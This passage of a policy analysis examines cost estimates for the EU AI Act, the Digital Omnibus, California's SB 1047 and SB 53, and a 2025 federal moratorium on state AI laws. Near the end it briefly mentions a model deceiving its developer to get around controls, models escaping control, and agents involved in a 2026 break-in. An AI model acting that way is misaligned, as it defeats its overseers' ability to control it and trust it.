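The Commission chose the fourth. It expected compliance to cost between €100 million and €500 million a year by 2025, assuming that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

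The raw figures came from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies in late 2020. The researchers assumed an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements, which covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The tasks would take about 343 hours and, at €32 an hour, cost €10,977. Outside services and extra staff raised the total to €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of the system's development cost.

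The Commission estimated that the Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It left out €10,733 for accuracy and robustness because it expected companies to test their products anyway, and it counted human oversight as a cost to the system's users. It then subtracted about a third for other work that companies would do even without a law.

It also left out the cost of setting up a quality management system, the company-wide procedures that keep products up to standard. The CEPS study estimated that a firm with 100 employees and no such system would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to create one and get its first product approved, then €71,400 a year. Most of these numbers came from one expert at Philips, though six of 11 respondents at a workshop thought they were the most realistic available. Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had quality management systems, so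 including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

The Commission did not estimate the benefits in euros. The tables attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) list the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable" because, according to a note, nobody can calculate the economic value of avoiding a rights violation. They list greater trust in AI as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that it could be estimated with much more data or many more assumptions. This was more honest than inventing a number, but it left legislators with a euro figure only for the costs.

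The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's draft assessments, had rejected the first version in December 2020. It asked how large the costs would be for the systems the law covered and how the Commission had chosen its list of high-risk uses. The Board approved a new draft in March 2021 but complained that the cost figures still lacked a clear justification and sources, and it asked staff to explain why those figures differed from the study's. The Commission published its proposal a month later.

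### Where the €31 billion came from

In July 2021, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. ITIF quickly put the figure in a headline, *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021). The Center considered the estimate incomplete because it left out the costs of entrepreneurs leaving Europe and startups losing investors, which ITIF (2021) calls "unquantifiable".

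CEPS replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which explains that the Center had probably applied the 17% unit cost to all AI spending in the EU. The arithmetic supports this. The higher of the study's two market forecasts puts EU investment in AI at €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion.

CEPS objected that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which its researchers had assumed to be 10% of the total, and that a company would pay the full 17% only if it was not already doing any of the required work. The Center had acknowledged elsewhere in its paper that the Act was mostly about high-risk AI, but it counted whole sectors, such as education, health and finance, as high-risk and arrived at 35% of the economy. CEPS answered that in education the Act covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, not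 every piece of software in a school.

CEPS's objection to the figure for small firms was weaker. The Center had written that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS said its own numbers were different and suggested that the Center had added the set-up cost to the yearly cost. But the study's researchers had also added the two, and reported a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450. The Center's figure was accurate as a maximum for a firm of 100 people with no quality system, but misleading as a typical cost, since a firm that already had such a system would pay much less.

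Neither side was neutral. CEPS was defending research that it had done for the Commission, and the Center opposed the bill.

### The same sum with different assumptions

All the totals below use the study's higher market forecast and cover 2021 to 2025.

| What the calculation includes | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| All AI, with no allowance for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| All AI, allowing for existing practice | €24.2 billion |
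| 10% of AI, allowing for existing practice | €2.4 billion |
| The same 10%, plus the cost of proving compliance | €4.4 billion |
| 35% of AI, plus the cost of proving compliance | €15.5 billion |

The researchers assumed that information technology, the best-prepared industry, already did half of the required work and that other industries would gradually catch up. These assumptions reduce the total cost by less than a quarter. Counting only high-risk systems reduces it by 90 percent, so nearly all of the gap comes from the share of AI that the law covers.

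According to ITIF, Mueller told a reporter that "the debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". He also said his figure included quality management systems. The €400,000 figure does include them, but the €31 billion matches the study's total without them.

The 10% is an assumption, and the study states that the true proportion was unknown. Each extra ten percentage points adds €4.4 billion, including the cost of proving compliance. The total would reach €31 billion if about 70% of AI systems were high-risk, a share that is hard to believe for a law that covers listed uses. But in 2021 there was no good evidence against a share of 20% or 30%, because legislators had not yet settled the list of uses.

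Other errors matter less. Most of the experts at a CEPS workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. Doubling that wage raises the yearly cost of one system from €29,277 to about €53,000, which is far less than the tenfold effect of the share. The €4.4 billion figure also assumes that every high-risk system needs an outside examination, which raises the estimate, although the Commission proposed to let most companies check their own systems.

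The forecast of a 20% fall in investment has the same weakness as the €31 billion figure. If the rules cover 10% of AI, total investment couldn't fall by 20% even if companies abandoned every covered project. For that to happen, the law would also have to deter them from investing in projects it doesn't regulate.

The study also left out the cost of bringing products to market later, which its researchers called major. Delay was the largest cost in the audit example, so this omission could be more serious than the wage. A later analysis for the UK government criticized the study for covering only compliance costs and omitting the effects on consumer prices and trust.

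A member could have used break-even reasoning even without a price for the benefits. The study's full total for 2025 is €1.45 billion, or just over €3 per person in the EU. The Center's method gives €11.4 billion, or about €25 per person. Many people who would pay €3 a year for protection against unfair hiring software and unsafe machines might refuse to pay €25.

The timing behind both five-year totals was also wrong. The researchers expected the law to take effect in 2022, but it did not become law until 2024. None of the high-risk duties applied by the end of 2025, so anything companies had spent on them by then was preparation.

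The 2021 figures have a larger gap for advanced AI, because they cover hiring software and medical devices but not the duties on companies that develop frontier models. Parliament and the Council added those duties after the Commission had made its proposal, in a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

### What help members of Parliament had

Members could draw on Parliament's own sources of analysis as well as the claims of the two sides. Parliament's research service writes briefings for them, much as the Congressional Research Service does for Congress, and has a unit that examines the Commission's impact assessments. Parliament's policy departments also commission studies for committees. One such study, *Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (Eager, Whittle and colleagues, 2020), was written for the industry committee ten months before the Act was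 proposed. It covers where AI would bring benefits and how to judge whether EU rules suited it.

Parliament also has a technology panel, STOA, made up of legislators, that commissions studies of new technologies. It is Parliament's closest equivalent to the old Office of Technology Assessment. But a study of what AI can do wouldn't have resolved this dispute, which was about how many products a legal definition covers.

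Haataja and Bryson, two outside researchers, examined the costs to individual organisations in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* They criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on the Center's.

Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, asked the lead members on two committees to order a substitute assessment from Parliament's own unit (Voss, 2022, *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*). He wanted to know how the Commission had arrived at 10%, whether it had counted lawyers' fees, and what would happen if small firms gave up on AI because of the rules.

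Voss's letter changed the study's "up to €400,000" for a quality management system to "at least €400,000". He compared this with the €1 million profit of a firm with €10 million in sales, and concluded that the Act would cut profits by 40%. But most of that cost arises only once, and the €71,400 a year after that would be about 7% of the same profit. He also repeated the claim that the rules could affect 35% of the economy, six months after CEPS had explained what was wrong with that number. And he wrote that the Scrutiny Board had rejected the first assessment because it predicted high costs, when the Board had complained that the costs were unclear.

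An assistant with the study and the Board's opinion open could have caught all of this in an afternoon, though that is far longer than it takes to read the phrase "40% of profits". They would also have needed to know that both documents existed, and that the relevant tables were spread over more than 20 pages near the end of a very long study.

### The Digital Omnibus

The argument about cost resumed after the Act became law. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, criticised EU regulation in an influential report on competitiveness, and the Commission's president promised simpler rules. Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, called the Act the first big test of that promise.

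On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on AI, data and cybersecurity. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. For AI, Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected to save companies at least €225 million a year by extending simpler paperwork to more small and medium-sized firms. The Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, depending on when technical standards and other aids were ready, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

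The estimated saving of €225 million is hard to reconcile with the 2021 assessment. In that assessment, the Commission said that complying with all the high-risk rules would cost €100 million to €500 million a year in total. It later expected to save about half of the upper figure just by simplifying documents for some firms. Growth in the AI market since 2021 may explain part of the discrepancy. The first estimate may also have been too low, or the second too high. Lighter duties may also protect people less, so the saving alone doesn't show whether the change is worthwhile.

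The earlier estimates reappeared in the debate over the new proposal. In March 2026 the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argued in the Parliament Magazine for a delay. The article's headline, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), uses the Center's total, but the article never explains it. The article does give DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year, which over five years would come to about half the Center's total. It also repeats the claims about 40% of profits and a 20% fall in investment.

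Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that a 50-person firm making a high-risk product would initially pay between €320,000 and €600,000. She took the lower figure from the 2021 study, where it is the top of the range for a firm of that size with no quality system. But she was writing about makers of machinery and medical devices, which were already under strict safety rules and are more likely to have a quality system. For a 50-person firm with one, the study's range is €159,000 to €202,000.

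Her best evidence was the case of a factory where animals kept setting off the safety barriers at night and stopping production. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but gave up after looking at what the Act would require. The 2021 figures did not include lost projects like this, which are real costs. But a camera that mistakes a worker for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running, so legislators might also want this kind of product tested.

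The missing standards were a stronger argument for delay than any of the cost estimates. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what a requirement like "robustness" means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide from its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A member could accept this reason for delay without believing any of the cost estimates.

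Legislators moved quickly. The Council agreed its position on March 13, 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees agreed theirs five days later, according to a European Parliament briefing (2026). Parliament could also draw on an outside study, *A Digital Omnibus* (European Parliament, 2026), which looks for overlaps between digital laws. The two institutions adopted the AI part of the package in mid-2026.

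The new law delays two sets of rules to fixed dates. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, which were due in August 2026, will apply from December 2, 2027. Rules for AI in products such as machinery move from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, legislators also added bans on AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented and on AI-made child sexual abuse material. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

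Critics disagreed about whether the Omnibus went too far or not far enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only bought itself time. Others thought the Omnibus gave away too much. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, one of the most controversial changes ends companies' duty to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The EU's data protection bodies worried that new powers for the Commission's AI Office could interfere with independent supervision of the EU's own use of AI.

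Raposo has a point about the delay, because a company that would have paid €29,277 in 2026 will face most of the same work in 2027. The postponement will reduce the cost only if the standards are ready in time to make that work easier. The standards bodies published the first one, on quality management systems, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

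## California's two frontier AI bills and the expert report between them

California's legislature passed two bills specifically for frontier models, both written by Senator Scott Wiener, whereas the EU added its duties for these models to a law mostly about other kinds of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed the second, SB 53, which requires much less of developers.

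### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. In June 2024, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that this was roughly ten times the computing used to train any existing model. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, the final bill also covered companies that spent at least $10 million modifying such a model. The bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever the company was based.

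Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan naming the tests it would run. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable precautions. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained. In the June version, critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale from an AI system acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

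Developers would also have to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have to identify their customers and find out whether those customers meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would help set auditing standards and update the definition of a covered model. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

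The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1. In August, Wiener dropped a proposed regulatory division and the criminal penalties for perjury. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate approved the final text the next day.

### How committee staff analysed the bill

Before a California committee votes on a bill, the committee's staff publish an analysis of existing law, what the bill would change and what it would cost the state. The analysis also quotes supporters and opponents and lists them by name, so a legislator who reads nothing else can learn who wants the bill and why.

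The section on existing law should show legislators what the law already provides. California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) included the state's general negligence rule, which makes people liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Under that rule, a victim could already sue a careless AI developer. The Assembly privacy committee listed three provisions about state departments but not the negligence rule.

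Staff on both committees considered what companies were already doing, but mainly to show that the bill was reasonable. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release. Assembly staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures that developers said they already followed. But when companies already follow a practice, requiring it adds less benefit as well as less burden. The bill's added benefit had to come from companies that would otherwise break their promises, drop them when competition got harder, or never make them. Neither analysis includes an estimate of that benefit.

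Staff were better at checking claims about the bill's text. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill put developers in a "catch-22" because they had to certify a model as safe before training it but couldn't test it until afterward. Senate staff replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous abilities. If it couldn't, it was still free to train the model with precautions. In June, Assembly staff quoted nearly the same complaint and agreed with it. They proposed abolishing the early exemption for supposedly safe models, which would remove the catch-22 but require a safety plan for every covered model.

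They had more trouble with uncertain harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". Senate staff answered by quoting Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, who took the risks seriously and supported the bill. This was a good answer to the claim that the fears were baseless, but it gave legislators no estimate of how likely the harm was or how much of the risk the bill would remove.

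Assembly staff were more open about what they didn't know. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and added that models above the bill's computing threshold might be harmless. They therefore proposed letting a state body change the threshold starting in 2027, which was sensible given their uncertainty.

The section on fiscal effect, like a federal budget estimate, deals with public money. An analysis of SB 53 the following year is typical. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning CalCompute would cost another $2.5 million. The committee also listed costs it couldn't estimate, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. Sixteen days later, legislators amended the bill so that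 a different department would receive incident reports.

### Open models, startups and weapons

The most serious objection to SB 1047 concerned open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). People who download a model can fine-tune it, or train it a little more for a new purpose. In the June version of the bill, the original developer stayed responsible until somebody else used 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, nearly a third of the computing used to train the smallest covered model.

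Assembly staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over such a wide range. They cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could start to change a model's behaviour. On those figures, an outsider could alter a model with one 65-millionth as much text as OpenAI used to train it.

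A cautious developer might respond by keeping its best models closed. Universities and startups that build on open models would then lose access, even though the bill placed no duty on them directly. Supporters could point out that the committee had narrowed the shutdown rule to copies the developer controls, so nobody would have to build a remote "kill switch" into a downloadable model. They could also argue that a developer has more reason to test a model before release if it can't undo the release or control what strangers do with the model.

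Wiener answered worries about startups by saying that the bill applied only to the handful of companies training the most expensive models. That addressed the direct costs, but the Chamber of Progress was worried about an indirect effect, that the rules would discourage newcomers from building frontier models and leave the field to the largest firms. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already controlled access to the computing power and large models that startups need. Early versions of the bill therefore required transparent prices for both.

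The Chamber of Commerce also suggested that companies might leave the state. An economic analysis published by CalChamber (2024) described one "AI-related industry" with 111,259 jobs, $24 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax, and said moving elsewhere could be attractive. The industry code it used covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so many of those jobs have little to do with AI. The size of an industry is also weak evidence of how a bill would affect it. If 1% of that tax base left, California would lose about $18.6 million a year, but SB 1047 would still apply to a developer that moved to Texas and kept selling in California.

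Supporters argued that the next generation of models might be dangerous in ways current ones were not. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR as saying it was no longer obvious that systems more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to cause catastrophic harm. The evidence for this was suggestive but not conclusive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its later analysis of SB 53, described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots for an hour to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and get detailed instructions for making them. The committee didn't compare these students with others using a search engine, so its account doesn't show how much danger the chatbots added.

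The same analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it searched for poisons instead. Within six hours, it had designed 40,000 potential chemical weapons. But SB 1047 would not have covered such a small, specialised system.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) gave a similar reason for vetoing the bill on September 29. He wrote that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same rules as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

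A bill that met both objections would be hard to write. Covering small models would bring in the startups and universities that opponents wanted to protect. A law based on high-risk uses would miss a model that is stolen, or that escapes its developer's control, before anyone has put it to use. Size is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows before training how much computing it plans to use, while it can't yet know what the model will be able to do.

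Newsom agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a disaster before acting, and thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence of how AI's abilities are developing. He offered no comparable evidence for his own concern that the bill might curtail innovation.

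Supporters thought the governor had exaggerated the burden. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 1047 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, so that description fits SB 53 better. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement on the California Senate's website.

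### What the experts recommended

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. They published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and released the final version in June.

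*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment. All 23 contributors listed a university or the Carnegie Endowment as their affiliation. The reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is likely to become.

The group first considered what should count as evidence. Medical policymakers can often ask for a randomised trial, but the science of testing AI is much less mature. The group therefore also accepted historical comparisons, computer simulations, and tests in which researchers try to provoke a system into behaving badly.

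Tobacco was the expert report's main example of what can happen when companies know more than the public. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line saying smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies knew, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that AI companies should share their internal research on risks. They wanted someone independent to check what AI companies say, because the tobacco companies had also distorted published findings.

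The group took its example of a harm that was still a forecast from the energy industry. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative. The group thought that outside assessment could have given governments this evidence sooner. It also cited the Stern Review, a study for the British government that put the long-term cost of ignoring climate change at 5% to 20% of GDP a year and the cost of cutting emissions at 1%. Other economists have objected that this result depends heavily on a low discount rate.

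The group's third case was the internet, whose designers had a small, trusted community in mind. In 1988 a student's program got out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. By then, insecure designs were already hard to replace. The group gives confusing estimates of the damage. It says that poor security costs the United States "millions of dollars" a year, but then puts consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

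These cases can't show how often early action is worthwhile. The group deliberately chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and the warnings in all three cases turned out to be right. It added shorter accounts of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, which it considers successes. But it included no case in which a warning proved false or a rule kept a useful product off the market.

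The recommendations depend more on how little outsiders know about AI companies than on history. In a 2024 index of what companies disclose, 14 large developers averaged 31% for information about how they reduce risks and 15% for information about their models' effects after release. If companies published their safety practices, legislators could better judge whether a stricter law was necessary. Third-party assessment would help them decide whether to believe the companies, and incident reporting would reveal harms that tests had missed. The group wanted this reporting to be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous activity that breaks a company's safety policy but not the law.

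Like the audit in the worked example, all of these measures have some option value, because they produce information while development continues.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The legislature used many of these recommendations in SB 53 but left out most of the SB 1047 duties that would have restricted what developers could do.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must include reasonable safeguards against critical harm | Developer chooses the safeguards, publishes them and must follow them |
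| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Customer checks by owners of computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Who keeps the definitions up to date | A new state board | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
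| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 1047's penalties would have applied when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows penalties when a developer fails to publish a document or follow its own plan, even if nobody is hurt.

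Some of the cuts came late. In August 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, SB 53 still required yearly outside audits from 2030 and set penalties of up to $10 million. On September 5, legislators removed the audits and reduced the maximum penalty to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. An outside tester who discovers a danger therefore has less protection than an employee. When the privacy committee considered the changes six days later, its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

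Dropping the audits went against the experts' emphasis on independent checking. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but they can comply without hiring any. The attorney general can act against false statements only after finding out that they are false. Illinois later adopted the kind of audit California had removed.

The experts had also cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to regulate, because a relatively small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. SB 53 puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although smaller ones that pass the computing threshold must report incidents and publish basic information. The Chamber of Commerce, which had warned that SB 1047 would hurt startups, quoted the experts' caution to argue that SB 53 should also cover small developers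 of dangerous models.

Anthropic supported SB 53, saying that it would make companies keep up practices that many already followed. It argued that without the law, developers might cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. This explains the benefit of SB 53 better than either committee explained the benefit of SB 1047, because it gives a reason why a legal duty could matter to companies that already comply. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because its competitors would have to do the same work.

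SB 53 passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 before the September changes, and it costs developers less than SB 1047 would have. Whether it is a better law depends on how much less protection it provides. Suppose, for illustration, that a law like SB 53 costs $50 million a year and removes 1% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, while a law like SB 1047 costs another $1 billion a year in delays and removes 10% of the risk. The lighter law is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5% a year. The stricter law does more good, after costs, if the chance is above about 1.1%. Staff called SB 1047 "not onerous" and SB 53 "very light-touch", but legislators would have needed numbers to make this comparison.

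### How much evidence should come first

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and nearly 100 other experts published in January 2025, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may choose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, AI's abilities may jump so suddenly that it is too late to prevent the harm. California legislative staff quoted this passage in more than one analysis of SB 53.

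Opponents of SB 1047 wanted California to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its guidance. They also pointed to an order by President Biden that required some developers to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump has since rescinded that order. The opponents' argument for waiting left out the risk that federal policy would change before the state acted.

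Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry used them. AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. If governments can't act without proof of harm, these companies have less reason to look for that proof or publish it. The researchers wanted early laws to focus on producing evidence.

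*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 article in *Science* with Rishi Bommasani as lead author, puts more weight on using evidence to guide policy, but also argues that policy should help produce that evidence. Both papers therefore support the sort of disclosure that SB 53 requires. They are less useful for judging a rule like SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, which would restrict companies before the evidence was complete.

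Legislators can reasonably want stronger evidence for a ban than for a duty to publish, as with the audit in the worked example. But a legislator who requires evidence from an actual catastrophe before acting cannot prevent the first one.

Evidence can also change while legislators are still deciding. Bommasani and colleagues reported that the evidence on weapons and loss of control grew between their March 2025 draft and their final report in June. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them.

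### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The first official accounts of the law's results are due on January 1, 2027, when the emergency office must begin reporting each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on reports from whistleblowers. Neither will name the companies. The Department of Technology must also advise on whether the law still covers the right developers. So legislators who want to judge the law in December 2026 have to rely mostly on what the companies have published.

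A narrow definition of an incident will limit what the incident reports contain. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if somebody dies or is injured. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that counts even without an injury, but only if it clearly makes a catastrophe more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much this could exclude. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that met that test. According to the privacy committee's staff, the bill covered some kinds of incident even without actual harm until it was amended in September 2025. That change saves companies some paperwork, but it leaves out some near misses, which are among the best evidence legislators could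 get about disasters that have not yet happened.

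## The 2025 vote on barring state AI laws

In May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. If the House's version had become law, California probably couldn't have enforced SB 53 until 2035, and the same would have been true of the later New York and Illinois laws. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

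Preemption is when a national law overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Congress often preempts state laws by replacing them with federal rules. This provision was a moratorium, or temporary ban, with no federal rules to replace the state laws.

### How the ban got into a budget bill

On Sunday, May 11, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included the moratorium. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the committee rejected an amendment to remove the ban and approved the text early that Wednesday. The vote was 29 to 24, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

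Republicans used a budget reconciliation bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats. But a reconciliation bill has to be about the budget. Under the Byrd Rule, a senator can object to a provision whose budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its policy goals. If the presiding officer agrees, keeping the provision takes 60 votes (Inside Global Tech, *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025).

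The ban therefore needed a connection to money. The bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to update its computer systems with AI, and Guthrie said the ban would "protect the integrity of this project". Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, replied that it "strains credulity" to call a ten-year ban on state laws a necessary condition of that spending.

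Haykel (2025) described the proposal's terms in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards. Under the proposal, states and local governments could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any software that used data analysis to produce a score or recommendation that materially influenced a human decision, which would include many programs older than ChatGPT. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to adopt, and general laws that treated AI like other technology. Shortly before the House vote, the drafters added an exception for criminal penalties.

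### Fifty sets of rules, or none

Supporters wanted to spare companies from following a different law in each state. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of that year, most of them in the states. It argued that differing state rules would discourage investment and weaken American companies against Chinese ones. In May, Sam Altman told senators it was hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of regulations. Haykel, who opposed the moratorium as written, agreed that preemption could save small companies money and make the law clearer.

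The number of bills is a poor measure of that cost, since most fail and some that pass overlap heavily, as the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois later did. A company that sells hiring software has a stronger complaint, because states disagree more about what such software may do. The argument about China also depends on how much state laws would slow American developers, which a count of bills doesn't measure.

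On the other side was the loss of protections that states had already adopted. Haykel examined individual state laws and judged how likely the ban was to void each one. Some of his examples were:

| State law | What it does | Risk of being voided |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI in employment | Bans uses of AI that discriminate, and requires employers to tell employees when they use it | Likely |
| Utah, AI policy | Requires companies to disclose, in some cases, that a customer is dealing with AI | Likely |
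| Texas, data privacy | Lets people opt out of automated profiling used for important decisions | Possible |
| Maine, facial surveillance | Restricts officials' use of facial recognition | Possible |
| California, AI in state agencies | Requires yearly analyses of threats to infrastructure | Unlikely |

Republicans had sponsored the Utah and Texas laws, so the ban did not simply set a Republican Congress against Democratic states. According to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025), a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress before the House vote that the ban's effect would be "sweeping and wholly destructive" of reasonable state efforts.

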